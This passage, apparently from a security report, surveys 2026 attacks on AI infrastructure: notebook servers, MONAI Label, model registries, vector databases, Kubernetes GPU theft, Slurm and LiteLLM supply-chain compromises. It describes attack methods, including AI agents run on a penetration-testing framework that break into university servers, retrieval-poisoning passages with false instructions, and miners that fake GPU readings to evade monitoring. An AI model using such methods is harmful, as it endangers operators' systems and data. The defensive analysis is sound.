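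Text can also be dangerous when a program uses it as a file name. In March 2026, Vladimir Tokarev of the security company Cyera published three flaws in LangChain and LangGraph, a related framework for agents. SkillSafe's *Langflow Exploited in 20 Hours* describes one of them, CVE-2026-34070, as a path traversal flaw in the code that loads saved prompts. As with SGLang's file uploads, the file name can lead to a different folder. An outsider cannot exploit the flaw if only the application's developer chooses which prompts to load.

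LlamaIndex, which connects language models to collections of documents, had a comparable problem with database queries. The simplest way to limit a search to one customer's documents is to paste the customer's name between single quotation marks in a command written in SQL, the usual language for databases. If the name is O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can put valid SQL after the apostrophe to read, change or delete other customers' documents.

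This is SQL injection, and CVE-2025-1793 covers cases of it in LlamaIndex's modules for storing and searching documents. Dong and colleagues count more than 17 variants across the project's database modules. LlamaIndex has a separate module for each of the many databases it supports, so developers can repeat the same query-building mistake in several modules, and fixing one does not fix the others.

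The remedy, known for decades, is to send the database the command and the values separately so that it never interprets a value as a command. Programmers who build applications on a language model also need to treat the model's output as untrusted. If the model chooses the search terms or filters, a user can influence them through an ordinary chat message without seeing the query. An attacker could also influence them by planting instructions in a document that the model reads.

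## Notebook servers, experiment trackers and vector databases exposed to the internet

Langflow lets people run code on a server from a web browser. Data scientists have worked this way for much longer in notebooks, documents that mix notes, charts and short pieces of code. Notebook programs began as tools for one person on one computer, where a login hardly mattered. Many now run on shared or public servers, as do tools for tracking experiments, labelling images and searching documents, often with little more protection than before.

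### How a Jupyter server gives its user a shell

Jupyter, the best-known notebook program, consists of a web page and a server. When a user runs code on the page, the browser sends it to the server, which passes it to a Python process and returns the output. That process can do anything the user's account can do on the machine, such as reading files or running system commands. Jupyter can also open a terminal in the browser, where the user can type system commands directly. Turning the terminal off adds little protection, because Python code can run the same commands.

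When Jupyter starts, it normally prints a link containing a long random token, and anyone who has the token can use the server. On a laptop, Jupyter listens only on 127.0.0.1, so the token is a second barrier. Users who want to reach Jupyter on a remote machine may make it listen on every network interface, which often leaves the token as the only barrier. Some people turn the token off because it is inconvenient, and others paste the link into a group chat.

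An exposed notebook server may run on a machine far more valuable than a laptop. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024) describes Jupyter as the main way AI researchers use supercomputers at universities and national laboratories.

In October 2023, *Qubitstrike* (Bill, 2023) described a campaign against exposed Jupyter servers. According to Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebooks targeted by cryptojackers*, the attackers opened the built-in terminal, looked around and downloaded a script. This didn't require a flaw in Jupyter. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, stopped rival miners, added the attackers' SSH key so they could return, and copied cloud credentials. It also tried to spread over SSH to related machines. The attackers controlled the infected machines through Discord and received the stolen credentials through Telegram.

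Other attackers destroyed data. DZone's *Real-World Cyberattacks Targeting Data Science Tools* describes an attack on a Jupyter honeypot in which a script encrypted every file in a chosen folder and then deleted itself. A researcher with no other copy of those files would have lost them.

A private server can still be at risk from a notebook that someone else wrote. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) cites CVE-2024-43805, a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw in JupyterLab, Jupyter's newer interface. Opening a malicious notebook let the attacker's script run in the victim's browser. Such a script can usually do whatever the logged-in user can do, and a Jupyter user can run commands. As in the DNS rebinding attack on Ray, a firewall may not help, because the victim's browser is already behind it.

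The study examined security fixes in the software used to deploy Jupyter and found 19 code changes that repaired failed protection mechanisms and 17 that repaired faulty access control. It attributes these flaws to Jupyter's design for a single local user, when many organizations now run it on corporate networks, in the cloud or on shared platforms.

### marimo: a terminal without a login check

marimo is a newer notebook program with about 20,000 stars on GitHub. Like Jupyter, it has a login and a terminal. The browser communicates with the server over WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that either side can send a message at any time.

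GitLab's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026) explains that marimo's terminal WebSocket endpoint did not check the user's login, although its other WebSocket endpoints did. It checked only the mode marimo was running in and whether the platform supported terminals. Anyone who could connect to the endpoint got a working terminal without a password. Endor Labs' *Root in One Request* adds that in marimo's default Docker images, the attacker's commands would commonly run as root. The flaw scores 9.3 on CVSS version 4.

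Developers had to add the login check to each endpoint separately, so one omission was enough to leave an endpoint unprotected. Checking every connection by default and exempting the few public pages by name is safer, for the same reason that an allowlist is safer than a blocklist.

marimo's advisory appeared on GitHub at 21:50 UTC on 8 April 2026. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that the first attack on its honeypots came 9 hours and 41 minutes later, less than half the time it had taken with Langflow in March. Sysdig had set up the honeypots only after reading the advisory, so other servers may have been attacked even sooner.

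The attacker first ran a short script to confirm that commands worked, and disconnected after nine seconds. Two minutes later, the attacker came back and explored by hand, mistyping at least one command. On the third visit, the attacker opened the file that held the server's fake cloud keys and searched for SSH keys, in less than three minutes. An hour later, the attacker came back and reread the file. Another 125 addresses scanned the honeypots in the first 12 hours without using the flaw.

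As it did with LMDeploy, Sysdig suggests that attackers are using AI to turn advisories into exploits. In this case, though, the exploration looked manual, and the exploit only required connecting to an address named in the advisory. Endor Labs says the advisory also contained a complete demonstration.

The attacks soon became more varied. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987 update*, counted 662 exploit events on Sysdig's honeypots from 11 to 14 April. They came from 11 or 12 sources (the report gives both numbers), and one operator was responsible for 195 of the events.

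That operator tried more than 15 ways of opening a reverse shell, apparently without success, then took a database password from the notebook's environment variables and used it to log in to a decoy PostgreSQL database. Another attacker found the password for a Redis server and repeatedly copied everything in its 16 databases. Blocking a notebook's outgoing connections therefore isn't enough if the notebook holds passwords for other systems, as it usually must to load data.

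A third attacker installed malware that receives commands over a blockchain-based network. The attacker hosted the malware in a Hugging Face Space with a name resembling that of the code editor VS Code. Spaces are normally small web applications for demonstrating models. This one contained no model, so a tool that scans models for malicious code would have had nothing to examine. None of the 16 reputation services Clark consulted flagged the address as malicious.

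Version 0.23.0 fixed the flaw, but operators might not have realized they needed to update. Sysdig lists versions up to 0.20.4 as affected, while marimo's *Security Release CWE 306 Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* lists versions up to 0.22.5. Anyone running a version in between could have read the narrower range and wrongly concluded they were safe. The flaw also had no CVE number for scanners to look up when the attacks began. CISA added it to the KEV catalog on 23 April, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026), 15 days after the advisory.

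### MONAI Label: a flaw that AI agents found first

Attackers exploited marimo only after an advisory was published. In September 2026, however, AI agents broke into university servers through a MONAI Label zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists.

MONAI Label is an open-source server for labelling medical scans. A specialist might outline the tumors in a few dozen scans, have the server train a model on them, and then correct the outlines the model suggests for the rest. The server therefore has to accept uploaded files and start training jobs, and the agents used both functions.

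The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which companies pay people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon's threat researchers found the attacker's Cairn server on 10 September. Like many of the servers attackers look for, it had been left open to the internet without a login, so Amazon could read its full history of prompts and results.

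The attacker had given the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and the goal "obtain shell access". Over about 48 hours, the agents chose their own steps and mostly failed. They spent 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's Redis database without success. On a GPU server, they tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations, and none worked.

The attack on MONAI Label went as follows, according to Amazon's account in The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) and other reports:

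1. The agents listed the functions that the server offered over the network and found one for uploading files.
2. They tested whether the name of an uploaded file could lead outside the upload folder. It could, so they were able to write files elsewhere on the server.
3. In a later session, they wrote a file with a special name that Python looks for and runs whenever it starts.
4. They asked the server to train a model. This started a new Python process, which ran their file and gave them a reverse shell as root.

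The second step is a path traversal. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder". If a server stores uploads in /data/scans and appends the user's filename to that path without checking it, a file named "../../notes.txt" ends up at /notes.txt. A program can prevent this by working out the final location before writing the file and rejecting any location outside the upload folder.

The agents took about 11 minutes to get from the first step to writing files. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, points out that they gained root access only in the later session, although some coverage suggests that they already controlled the server when they wrote the files. After the first break-in, the attacker helped the agents by giving them a route into a second university's network, which ran the same software, and told them to attack other machines there.

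Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it. It is only moderately confident that the attacker was linked to China, based on prompts in Simplified Chinese, timestamps in China's time zone and the choice of targets. Reed objects that an attacker can easily fake the language and timestamps.

The episode is stronger evidence of AI agents' speed than of their skill. Path traversal is one of the oldest mistakes in web software, and MONAI Label has its login off by default, so the agents could test the upload function freely. They made no progress against the two targets that lacked such an easy opening. But a specialized research tool may have gone unexamined for years because few people had a reason to examine it. That obscurity offers much less protection against agents that can try every address on a list.

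Amazon did not name the software in its report. The Hacker News identified it as MONAI Label on 24 November, and a day later Reed inferred the same from an advisory on GitHub that credits Amazon. The public response took place within little more than a week:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | The attacks begin |
| 10 September | Amazon finds the Cairn server |
| 18 November | The maintainers publish the advisory |
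| 20 November | Amazon publishes its report |
| 22 November | Version 0.8.6 fixes the flaw |
| 23 November | CISA adds CVE-2026-133968 to KEV |
| 26 November | Deadline for US federal agencies |

The advisory came ten weeks after Amazon discovered the flaw, though it isn't clear how much of that time the maintainers had. By Reed's dates, the flaw was then public for four days before a fixed release was available.

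Reed also noticed that CISA's annotation on the CVE record still listed no known exploitation, although attackers had been using the flaw since September, according to the same record. CISA's annotations are therefore poor evidence that a flaw has gone unused. This includes the similar annotations for vLLM, PyTorch and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, most of which were made within days of disclosure.

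The related MONAI library, which developers use to build medical imaging models, had similar problems. OSV's *GHSA-9rg3-9pvr-6p27* describes a function that unpacked a downloaded archive without checking where its files would go. MONAI already unpacked archives safely elsewhere, so the developers knew about the danger and missed one place. DevGuard's *GHSA-rghg-q7wp-9767* (2026), published on 18 August, records a command injection flaw with a score of 8.6. The Japanese coordination center JPCERT/CC had reported the flaw on 5 February and 11 March but received no reply.

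### Experiment trackers and model registries

Training a model usually takes many attempts, and an experiment tracker records the settings, results and files of each one. A model registry lists the finished models and their versions, and records which version is in use. MLflow, a popular open-source program, does both.

Suppose the shop's product assistant runs on version 7 of its model. The inference server looks up whichever version is labeled "production" in the registry, so nobody has to change the server's settings for every new release. After testing version 8, an engineer moves the label to it, and the server loads the new version the next time it checks the registry or restarts.

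An attacker who can write to the model registry can upload their own version of a model and move the label that the inference server follows to that version. The server then fetches the replacement through its normal connection, and the logs would show an ordinary update. The attacker never has to contact the inference server, which may be behind a strict firewall.

The model's format determines what the attacker gains. If the model is a pickle file and the inference server loads it without restrictions, the attacker can run code on that server. With safetensors weights alone, the attacker can only change the model's answers, but this may be harder to notice. A replacement model could answer almost every question correctly but recommend a fraudulent website when a customer asks about refunds.

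Read access is also valuable to an attacker, because a tracker's records can include the models themselves and passwords that careless engineers sometimes save among a run's settings. Trackers store and retrieve files for their users, so a path traversal vulnerability like the one in MONAI Label would be serious in a tracker too. An attacker might use it to read the company's cloud storage key, or to overwrite a model file without changing the registry's labels.

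Many teams let every member write to the registry because they all need to save experiments. A registry that separates permission to save experiments from permission to choose the production model limits the damage from one stolen password.

### Vector databases and recovering text from embeddings

A vector database stores an embedding for each passage of a company's documents, and usually the passage itself. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Chroma, Qdrant, Weaviate and Milvus are common open-source vector databases.

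If such a database is open to the internet without a login, an attacker can request the documents without exploiting a flaw like the SQL injection in LlamaIndex. Some operators therefore keep the text in a separate, better protected system and leave only the embeddings in the vector database, mistakenly believing that a list of numbers reveals nothing.

An embedding of 1,024 numbers at two bytes each takes up 2,048 bytes, which is more than enough room for a 30-word English sentence of about 180 bytes. That doesn't prove the embedding contains the words. But search works only if passages with different meanings get different embeddings, so the numbers have to preserve much of what makes each passage distinct.

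The easiest way to exploit this is to guess the stored text, because an embedding model gives the same sentence practically the same numbers every time. Suppose a clinic stores sentences of the form "Patient 4471 takes" followed by the name of a drug. An attacker who knows the pattern can embed the sentence with each of 1,000 drug names and look for the result that matches the stored numbers. The 1,000 calls to the embedding model cost very little.

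An attacker who doesn't know the pattern can train a model to reconstruct text from its embedding. The training data is easy to produce by running public text through an embedding model and pairing each passage with its embedding. The trained model makes a first guess at the hidden passage. The attacker then computes an embedding for the guess, compares it with the stored one, and has the model correct the guess, repeating this until the two embeddings are very close.

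Both methods work best if the attacker has access to the operator's embedding model. Many operators use one of a few popular models, and the length of the lists helps an attacker identify which. Long passages are harder to recover than short ones, because the embedding model compresses both into the same number of values. Names, diagnoses and amounts of money are often the details that matter most, and they may still be recoverable even when the exact wording is not.

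An attacker with write access can also control what the application's model reads. For example, the attacker can add a passage that begins with a common question, such as "How do I return a product?", and continues with false instructions. When a customer asks something similar, the passage will probably be among the closest matches, and the model will receive it as if it were the shop's own policy.

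## Kubernetes clusters and the theft of GPU time

Organizations with many GPUs often run their notebooks, training jobs and inference servers on one shared cluster managed by Kubernetes, an open-source scheduler for containers. Kubernetes has long had logins and detailed permissions, but *Understanding Current Threats to Kubernetes Environments*, a report from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group, attributes most security failures to wrong settings and accounts with more permissions than they need.

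### How Kubernetes places a job on a GPU

Users submit work to Kubernetes as pods. A pod is one or more containers that start together on one machine, called a node. Suppose the shop's engineers submit a training pod that requests four GPUs. A program on each node, the device plugin, has already reported the node's GPU count to Kubernetes. The scheduler rules out nodes with fewer than four free GPUs, ranks the others and assigns the pod to the highest-ranked one. The node then starts the containers, and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives them access to the GPUs.

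Administrators often keep ordinary programs off expensive GPU nodes by marking those nodes with a "taint". The scheduler puts a pod on a tainted node only if the pod's description includes a matching "toleration". But anyone who can write a pod's description can normally add a toleration, so taints do little to stop an attacker, though they prevent ordinary pods from being placed on GPU nodes by accident.

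Once Kubernetes assigns a GPU to a pod, it counts the GPU as taken, even if the pod leaves it idle. It also doesn't track programs started directly on a node, so a cryptocurrency miner started that way can occupy a GPU that Kubernetes lists as free.

### What one compromised job can reach

Every pod runs under a service account, which is an identity for programs. By default, Kubernetes puts a token for this account in a file inside the container. A program can present the token to the API server, which receives all commands for the cluster. The account's roles determine what it may do. A role might allow it to list pods or read stored passwords, either across the cluster or only in one namespace, a division of the cluster that often belongs to one team.

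An attacker who can create pods in a namespace can run one under any service account there and copy that account's token, because whoever writes a pod's description chooses its service account. The attacker can also use the new pod to read the namespace's stored passwords.

Unit 42 describes an attack of this kind on a cryptocurrency exchange in mid-2025 and links it to North Korea. The attackers took over a developer's computer and used the developer's cloud session to start a malicious pod, which gave them the token of an account used to automate software releases. They used that account's broad permissions to read passwords throughout the cluster, put a backdoor in a production pod, and move on to the exchange's cloud systems, from which they stole millions.

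Attackers can also move between jobs through shared storage. Training jobs often mount the same network folder because datasets and checkpoints are too large to copy for every job. If a compromised job can write to that folder, it can replace another user's checkpoint with a malicious pickle file, whose code may run when that user's job next loads it. The attacker needs no Kubernetes permissions to do this.

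An attacker can also use the cloud metadata service, which was the target of the attack on the LMDeploy honeypot. Here the attacker is already running code on the node, so they do not need to forge a request. Unless the operator blocks access to the service, a pod may be able to get the node's credentials, which might give access to other teams' storage.

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found suspicious activity that might indicate token theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025. The share with a confirmed theft is probably much lower, because the measure is loose and the company sells products that detect such activity.

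### Kubeflow dashboards in 2020 and 2021

Kubeflow is a set of machine learning tools for Kubernetes, including notebooks and pipelines (sequences of containers that prepare data and train a model). Users control it from a dashboard that, by default, was reachable only from inside the cluster, so they had to open a tunnel through the API server to see it. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) explains that some users avoided this step by changing a network setting, which exposed the dashboard to the public internet. Anyone who found it could start containers.

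In April 2020, Microsoft noticed the same suspicious container image on tens of clusters, most of which ran Kubeflow. The image contained XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner. According to Microsoft, the attackers got in through an exposed Kubeflow dashboard and used a service account to deploy the miner. Microsoft also demonstrated two ways to start a malicious container from the dashboard. Kubeflow let users choose any image for a new notebook server, so an attacker could choose the miner's image. The attacker could also open a normal notebook and use its service account, which by default had permission to deploy containers.

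Microsoft advised operators to allow only trusted images, but a year later attackers found a way around that advice. *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) reports that they ran miners in containers created from unmodified TensorFlow images, which came from the official account on Docker Hub, a public image library. An operator who checked only image names would have seen nothing odd, since machine learning clusters normally run TensorFlow.

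The attackers created pipelines on many clusters at the same moment, so they had probably scanned for targets beforehand. On each cluster, one container listed the available CPUs and GPUs. A second then mined cryptocurrency on the CPU with XMRig, and a third mined on the GPU with Ethminer.

### The 2026 Argo Workflows campaign

Kubeflow's pipelines are built on Argo Workflows, which runs sequences of jobs on Kubernetes. Some teams use Argo Workflows without Kubeflow. Intezer's *New Attacks on Kubernetes via Misconfigured Argo Workflows* notes that the makers of Argo Workflows advertised it for machine learning.

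Between 13 and 23 June 2026, attackers compromised thousands of Linux machines, mainly in large Kubernetes clusters, according to a summary by Wiz (2026). They got in through known flaws in Argo Workflows and in Gogs, a program for hosting code, and installed cryptocurrency miners. They then spread to more than 300 other nodes by using stolen service account tokens and escaping from privileged containers. These containers have almost all the host's powers, so escaping from one doesn't require a flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit or driver. Wiz does not say how many of the clusters ran AI jobs, so this may have been a general attack on Kubernetes that affected some machine learning teams.

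Wiz also doesn't identify the Argo flaw. One Argo flaw that became public in May affected strict mode, which is supposed to limit users to workflows an administrator has approved. NVD's *CVE-2026-42296* (2026) records that anyone allowed to create workflows could bypass this mode, choose a different service account and add tolerations for the nodes that control the cluster.

### From data scientist to administrator

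Red Hat's OpenShift AI, a commercial platform for machine learning on Kubernetes, has had similar flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-10725* explains that a data scientist with an ordinary notebook account could become administrator of the whole cluster. The cause was one line of permissions, which BeyondMachines' *Critical privilege escalation flaw in Red Hat OpenShift AI enables cluster takeover* identifies as a rule that gave every logged-in user a role for submitting batch jobs. An attacker would probably then have submitted a job under a powerful service account.

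The flaw has a severity score of 9.9, but Red Hat rated it "Important", one step below "Critical", because the attacker must log in first (The Hacker News, 2025). A login is a weaker barrier on this kind of platform than on most, because the platform is meant to let many people run their own code. An outsider could also gain a notebook's permissions if a user opened a malicious model file in it.

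Three flaws in the platform's pipeline software followed in 2026. In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18620*, a user could start a pipeline under a more privileged service account by naming that account in the request. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18621* describes an older version of the interface that skipped the security checks added to the newer one, so a user with editing rights in one namespace could gain root on the node. In both of these cases, a highly privileged program carried out a request without checking whether the user was allowed to make it.

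The third, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18608*, concerns the pipelines' operator, a program that installs and manages other software on the cluster. It had unnecessary permissions to run commands in pods and rewrite cluster-wide roles. An attacker would have to take over the operator first, but would then control the cluster. Unit 42 has since released a tool, introduced in *OperTraitors* (Yakim, 2026), for finding operators with excessive permissions.

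### Slurm and the MUNGE key

Many supercomputers and some large training clusters use the scheduler Slurm, which runs jobs under people's ordinary Linux accounts. When a command arrives from another machine, Slurm must verify the sender. Most sites use MUNGE for this, a service that runs on every machine with the same secret key. MUNGE on the sender's machine issues a credential containing the user's identity and a code computed with the key. MUNGE on the receiving machine checks the code, much as TensorRT-LLM checks its signed messages.

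*CVE-2026-25506* (Dunlap, 2026) disclosed that any local user could make MUNGE reveal key material and use it to forge credentials for anyone. The user could trigger the leak by sending a message with an oversized length field, which overflowed a buffer. The flaw affected versions 0.5 to 0.5.17 and had a severity score of 7.7. Titouan Lazard of the security company LEXFO found it during an audit, and there was no sign that attackers had used it.

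Tim Wickberg, who directs Slurm's development at NVIDIA, told sites to treat the flaw as one that gives local users root access. His advice is a better guide than the score because a university cluster may have hundreds of account holders, and an attacker needs only one stolen password to get the local account the attack requires.

Dunlap, who maintains MUNGE, told sites to install version 0.5.18 and then schedule downtime to replace the key. Wickberg advised against replacing the key if the site updated promptly, because there is no safe way to do so while the cluster is running. His advice avoids interrupting jobs that may have run for weeks, but an update does not invalidate a key that someone has already copied. A site with many users it doesn't know well should probably replace the key at its next planned shutdown.

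Later that year, Wickberg's announcement of Slurm 26.05.4 listed fixes for a file-copying function that skipped a credential check, unsafe text in database queries, and a way for operators to alter administrators' accounts. Customers with support contracts had been able to request the patches since 19 August.

### What an hour of stolen GPU time is worth

Prices for GPUs, cryptocurrency and model access vary by provider and week, so the amounts below are assumed round figures for one high-end GPU, chosen to show how the three compare.

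| One hour of a GPU | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | Market price | $3.00 |
| Electricity | 0.7 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.07 |
| Income from mining | $1 a day | $0.04 |
| Income from reselling model access | 1.2 million tokens at 50 cents per million | $0.60 |

The owner's loss depends on whether the GPU was needed. If the owner has to rent a replacement, the loss is $3. If the GPU was idle, the loss is little more than the cost of the electricity. The thousand-machine cluster that attackers hijacked in the second ShadowRay campaign would have cost over $3 million a year to rent, or about $340 an hour, but its owner lost that much only if the miner displaced useful work.

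Mining earns the thief 4 cents, which is less than the electricity costs. On these assumptions, mining is profitable only for someone who doesn't pay for the electricity. GPU mining was more lucrative at the time of the 2021 Kubeflow attacks. Ethminer mined Ethereum, which stopped using miners in September 2022. Even if mining income were ten times higher than assumed, it would be only 13% of the rent.

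Selling model access pays better than mining. Providers charge per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A GPU that generates 1,000 tokens a second produces 3.6 million in an hour. The table assumes that customers keep the GPU busy a third of the time and pay $0.50 per million tokens, half the assumed market price. But the thief has to find customers and keep the server online for them, while a miner needs no customers and can start earning within minutes. A thief can also sell model access without a GPU, by stealing a company's access keys for a commercial model. Microsoft (2026) lists such keys among the assets at risk in recent attacks on AI servers, including one on a LiteLLM gateway where the attackers also installed a miner.

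### Why attackers mine on the CPU of a GPU server

XMRig mostly mines Monero, whose designers chose calculations that suit ordinary processors and gain little from a GPU, but XMRig is still common on AI servers. Trend Micro reports that attackers installed a Monero miner through Langflow in 2026, and the security company Darktrace examined an AI server that had XMRig on it. Sean Malone, security chief at BeyondTrust, said the Darktrace case fits a pattern familiar in cloud attacks since at least 2018, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

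Malone's explanation fits most of these cases. An attacker who wanted the GPUs would presumably install software that uses them. One who installs only XMRig is probably running the same script on every Linux machine they can get into, and happened to get into this one through its AI software.

Attackers have other reasons to choose the CPU, though. Monero releases 0.6 coins about every two minutes, or 18 an hour, and miners share them in proportion to the number of guesses, called hashes, each computes. Suppose all the miners together compute 5 billion hashes a second, a large server processor computes 50,000, and a coin sells for $300. The processor's share is one part in 100,000, so it earns 0.00018 coins an hour, or about 5 cents. The GPU in the table earned roughly the same, although it would rent for far more. Mining on the CPU also leaves the GPUs free for the owner's jobs, so nobody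 complains that training has slowed down.

Earning five cents an hour per machine is worthwhile only with many machines. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes a botnet that mostly infected AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama. If each of its more than 3,400 servers had a processor like the one above, the botnet would earn about $4,400 a day. The real figure is surely lower, since many servers are smaller.

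Some attackers want the GPUs. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes a campaign against ComfyUI, an image-generation program, that used XMRig and lolMiner to mine the cryptocurrencies Monero and Conflux, respectively. The attackers also used the servers to relay internet traffic. Others care more about passwords. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes a worm that spreads through exposed Kubernetes, Ray and database servers, collecting credentials and removing a rival group's software.

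### How operators detect mining, and how miners hide

The most obvious sign of GPU mining is heavy GPU use without a matching job. Operators can check for this by comparing each GPU's utilization with the scheduler's list of jobs, and a busy GPU that is listed as free in Kubernetes deserves immediate attention. GPU use during training also tends to rise and fall as the program waits for data or saves a checkpoint, while a miner can run at a constant level for weeks.

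Miners also have to contact a pool, directly or through a relay, to receive work and report results. This traffic is small but regular. Training nodes usually have little reason to contact unfamiliar addresses, so an operator can block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of approved addresses. This is easier than recognizing every mining pool.

Finally, operators can look for unauthorized jobs. Weizman recommends checking the command each TensorFlow container runs, because in the 2021 attacks the miner was visible in the command but not in the image. *Detecting new crypto mining attack targeting Kubeflow and TensorFlow* (Chierici, 2021) uses Falco, an open-source program that monitors running containers.

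Attackers can evade each of these checks, most simply by mining more slowly. In the second ShadowRay campaign, the mining program requested only 60% of a cluster's processors, so an alarm set at 90% would never go off. If a full-speed miner runs for five days before someone removes it and a 60% miner runs for thirty, the slower one earns 3.6 times as much.

Other attackers falsify GPU measurements. In late October 2026, attackers got into a server through an exposed Ray job agent, ran jobs that listed its GPUs, and obtained root access. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports that they installed separate miners for the CPU and GPU and replaced the NVIDIA library that supplies readings to monitoring tools. The replacement always reported 0% utilization, with random temperatures of 36 to 46°C and random power readings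 of 100 to 200 watts. A rootkit, software that hides other programs from the operating system's own tools, concealed the miners and reloaded at every restart. The attackers sent commands through the anonymity network Tor.

This malware can't change the readings of a power meter outside the machine. If eight GPUs each draw 600 watts but report 150, the meter will show 3,600 watts that the server's own readings don't account for. A firewall elsewhere on the network would still see the connections to Tor.

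Stopping the miner may not end the infection. The ComfyUI attackers added a fake "GPU Performance Monitor" component that downloaded their software again every six hours. Rebuilding the server from a clean image is safer than deleting the programs one by one, provided the operator also replaces any passwords and tokens stored on the server.

The monitoring system can help an attacker. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter publishes each GPU's model, utilization, memory use and power consumption over the network. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers exposing these readings to the internet without a login. Together they had over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million. An attacker could use the readings to choose the most powerful machines and see when they were idle.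 About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging functions that an outsider could use to exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it (CVE-2026-47483, severity score 8.2). A crash stops the readings, so operators need an alarm for missing readings as well as high ones.

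## LiteLLM: a poisoned package and an exploited gateway

Attackers can steal a company's access keys for commercial models rather than its GPU time. Many companies keep all of these keys in one program, an LLM gateway. LiteLLM, the most popular open-source gateway, is present in about a third of cloud environments, according to the Wiz study *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026). In 2026, attackers got the keys by putting malicious code into LiteLLM's own releases and by breaking into gateways that were already running.

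### What a gateway does with keys

Suppose the shop uses an OpenAI model for its product assistant and an Anthropic model for translation. Without a gateway, each program needs a key and interface code for its provider. With LiteLLM as the gateway, both programs send it requests in the same format, along with a "virtual key" that LiteLLM issued to their team. LiteLLM checks the virtual key and the team's budget, attaches the provider's real key, forwards the request and records the cost.

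This protects the shop if a virtual key leaks, because the thief can spend only up to that team's limit and an administrator can cancel the key without affecting anyone else. But the gateway needs the real keys for every request, so it must store them in a form it can use, normally in environment variables or a database. An attacker who can run code in the gateway can therefore read them.

### March 2026: a security scanner leaks the publishing passwords

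The first attack on LiteLLM's releases began with Trivy, an open-source scanner for known vulnerabilities that LiteLLM's build system ran automatically. Akamai (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP had stolen an access token from Trivy's developers through a misconfigured workflow. On 19 March, the group used the token to plant malicious code in the scanner.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three choices for what followed. LiteLLM had not pinned its version of Trivy, so its build system picked up the malicious one. The scan ran in the same environment as the release step. The publishing passwords were stored there as ordinary variables, which the scanner could read.

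On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed 13 minutes later by 1.82.8. LiteLLM's public source code was unchanged, so reading it would not have revealed the malware. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that in 1.82.7 the malicious code ran when a program loaded the gateway module. Version 1.82.8 also contained a ".pth" file, which Python processes every time it starts, so the malware ran whenever anyone used Python on the machine, even for a program unrelated to LiteLLM.

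The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. If it found a Kubernetes token, it tried to read every stored password in the cluster and start a privileged container on each node, from which it could install a backdoor on the host.

### How a bug exposed the malware

McMahon (2026), in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, describes how the research company FutureSearch noticed the attack. One of its engineers used a code editor with a plugin that depended on LiteLLM, and the plugin installed the new version automatically. The ".pth" file started a second Python process to do the stealing. That process also read the ".pth" file on startup and launched another, and the processes multiplied until the machine crashed. The engineer investigated with help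 from an AI coding agent, and FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI.

The crash was a mistake by the attackers. Version 1.82.7 lacked the ".pth" file that caused it, and on its own that version might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The attackers also tried to slow the response. Someone using the project owner's account closed the public discussion of the attack, and hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

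Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more reliable because it imposed the quarantine and keeps the download records. Many of the downloads probably came from automated build systems, so the number of affected organizations is unknown.

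Many people install whatever version of LiteLLM is newest. Users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes. The malicious versions accounted for 119,000 of these installations, or 46%. Most of the other installations presumably specified an older version. FutureSearch found that of 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% would have accepted the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because its developers had specified exact versions of everything in it.

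### October 2026: the official pipeline builds the malware

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system, replaced its permanent PyPI password with short-lived credentials and began signing its Docker images. Seven months later, attackers used the revised system to build, sign and publish malware.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a mistake in May:

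1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. It contained the master key to an experimental service for running AI agents. The team soon removed the file and decided to cancel the exposed keys, but never canceled that one.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the service. To let its agents propose code changes, the team had given the service a GitHub token with all the powers of the organization's owner, and the attacker took it.
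3. The attacker used the token to run build jobs that copied other passwords, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers.
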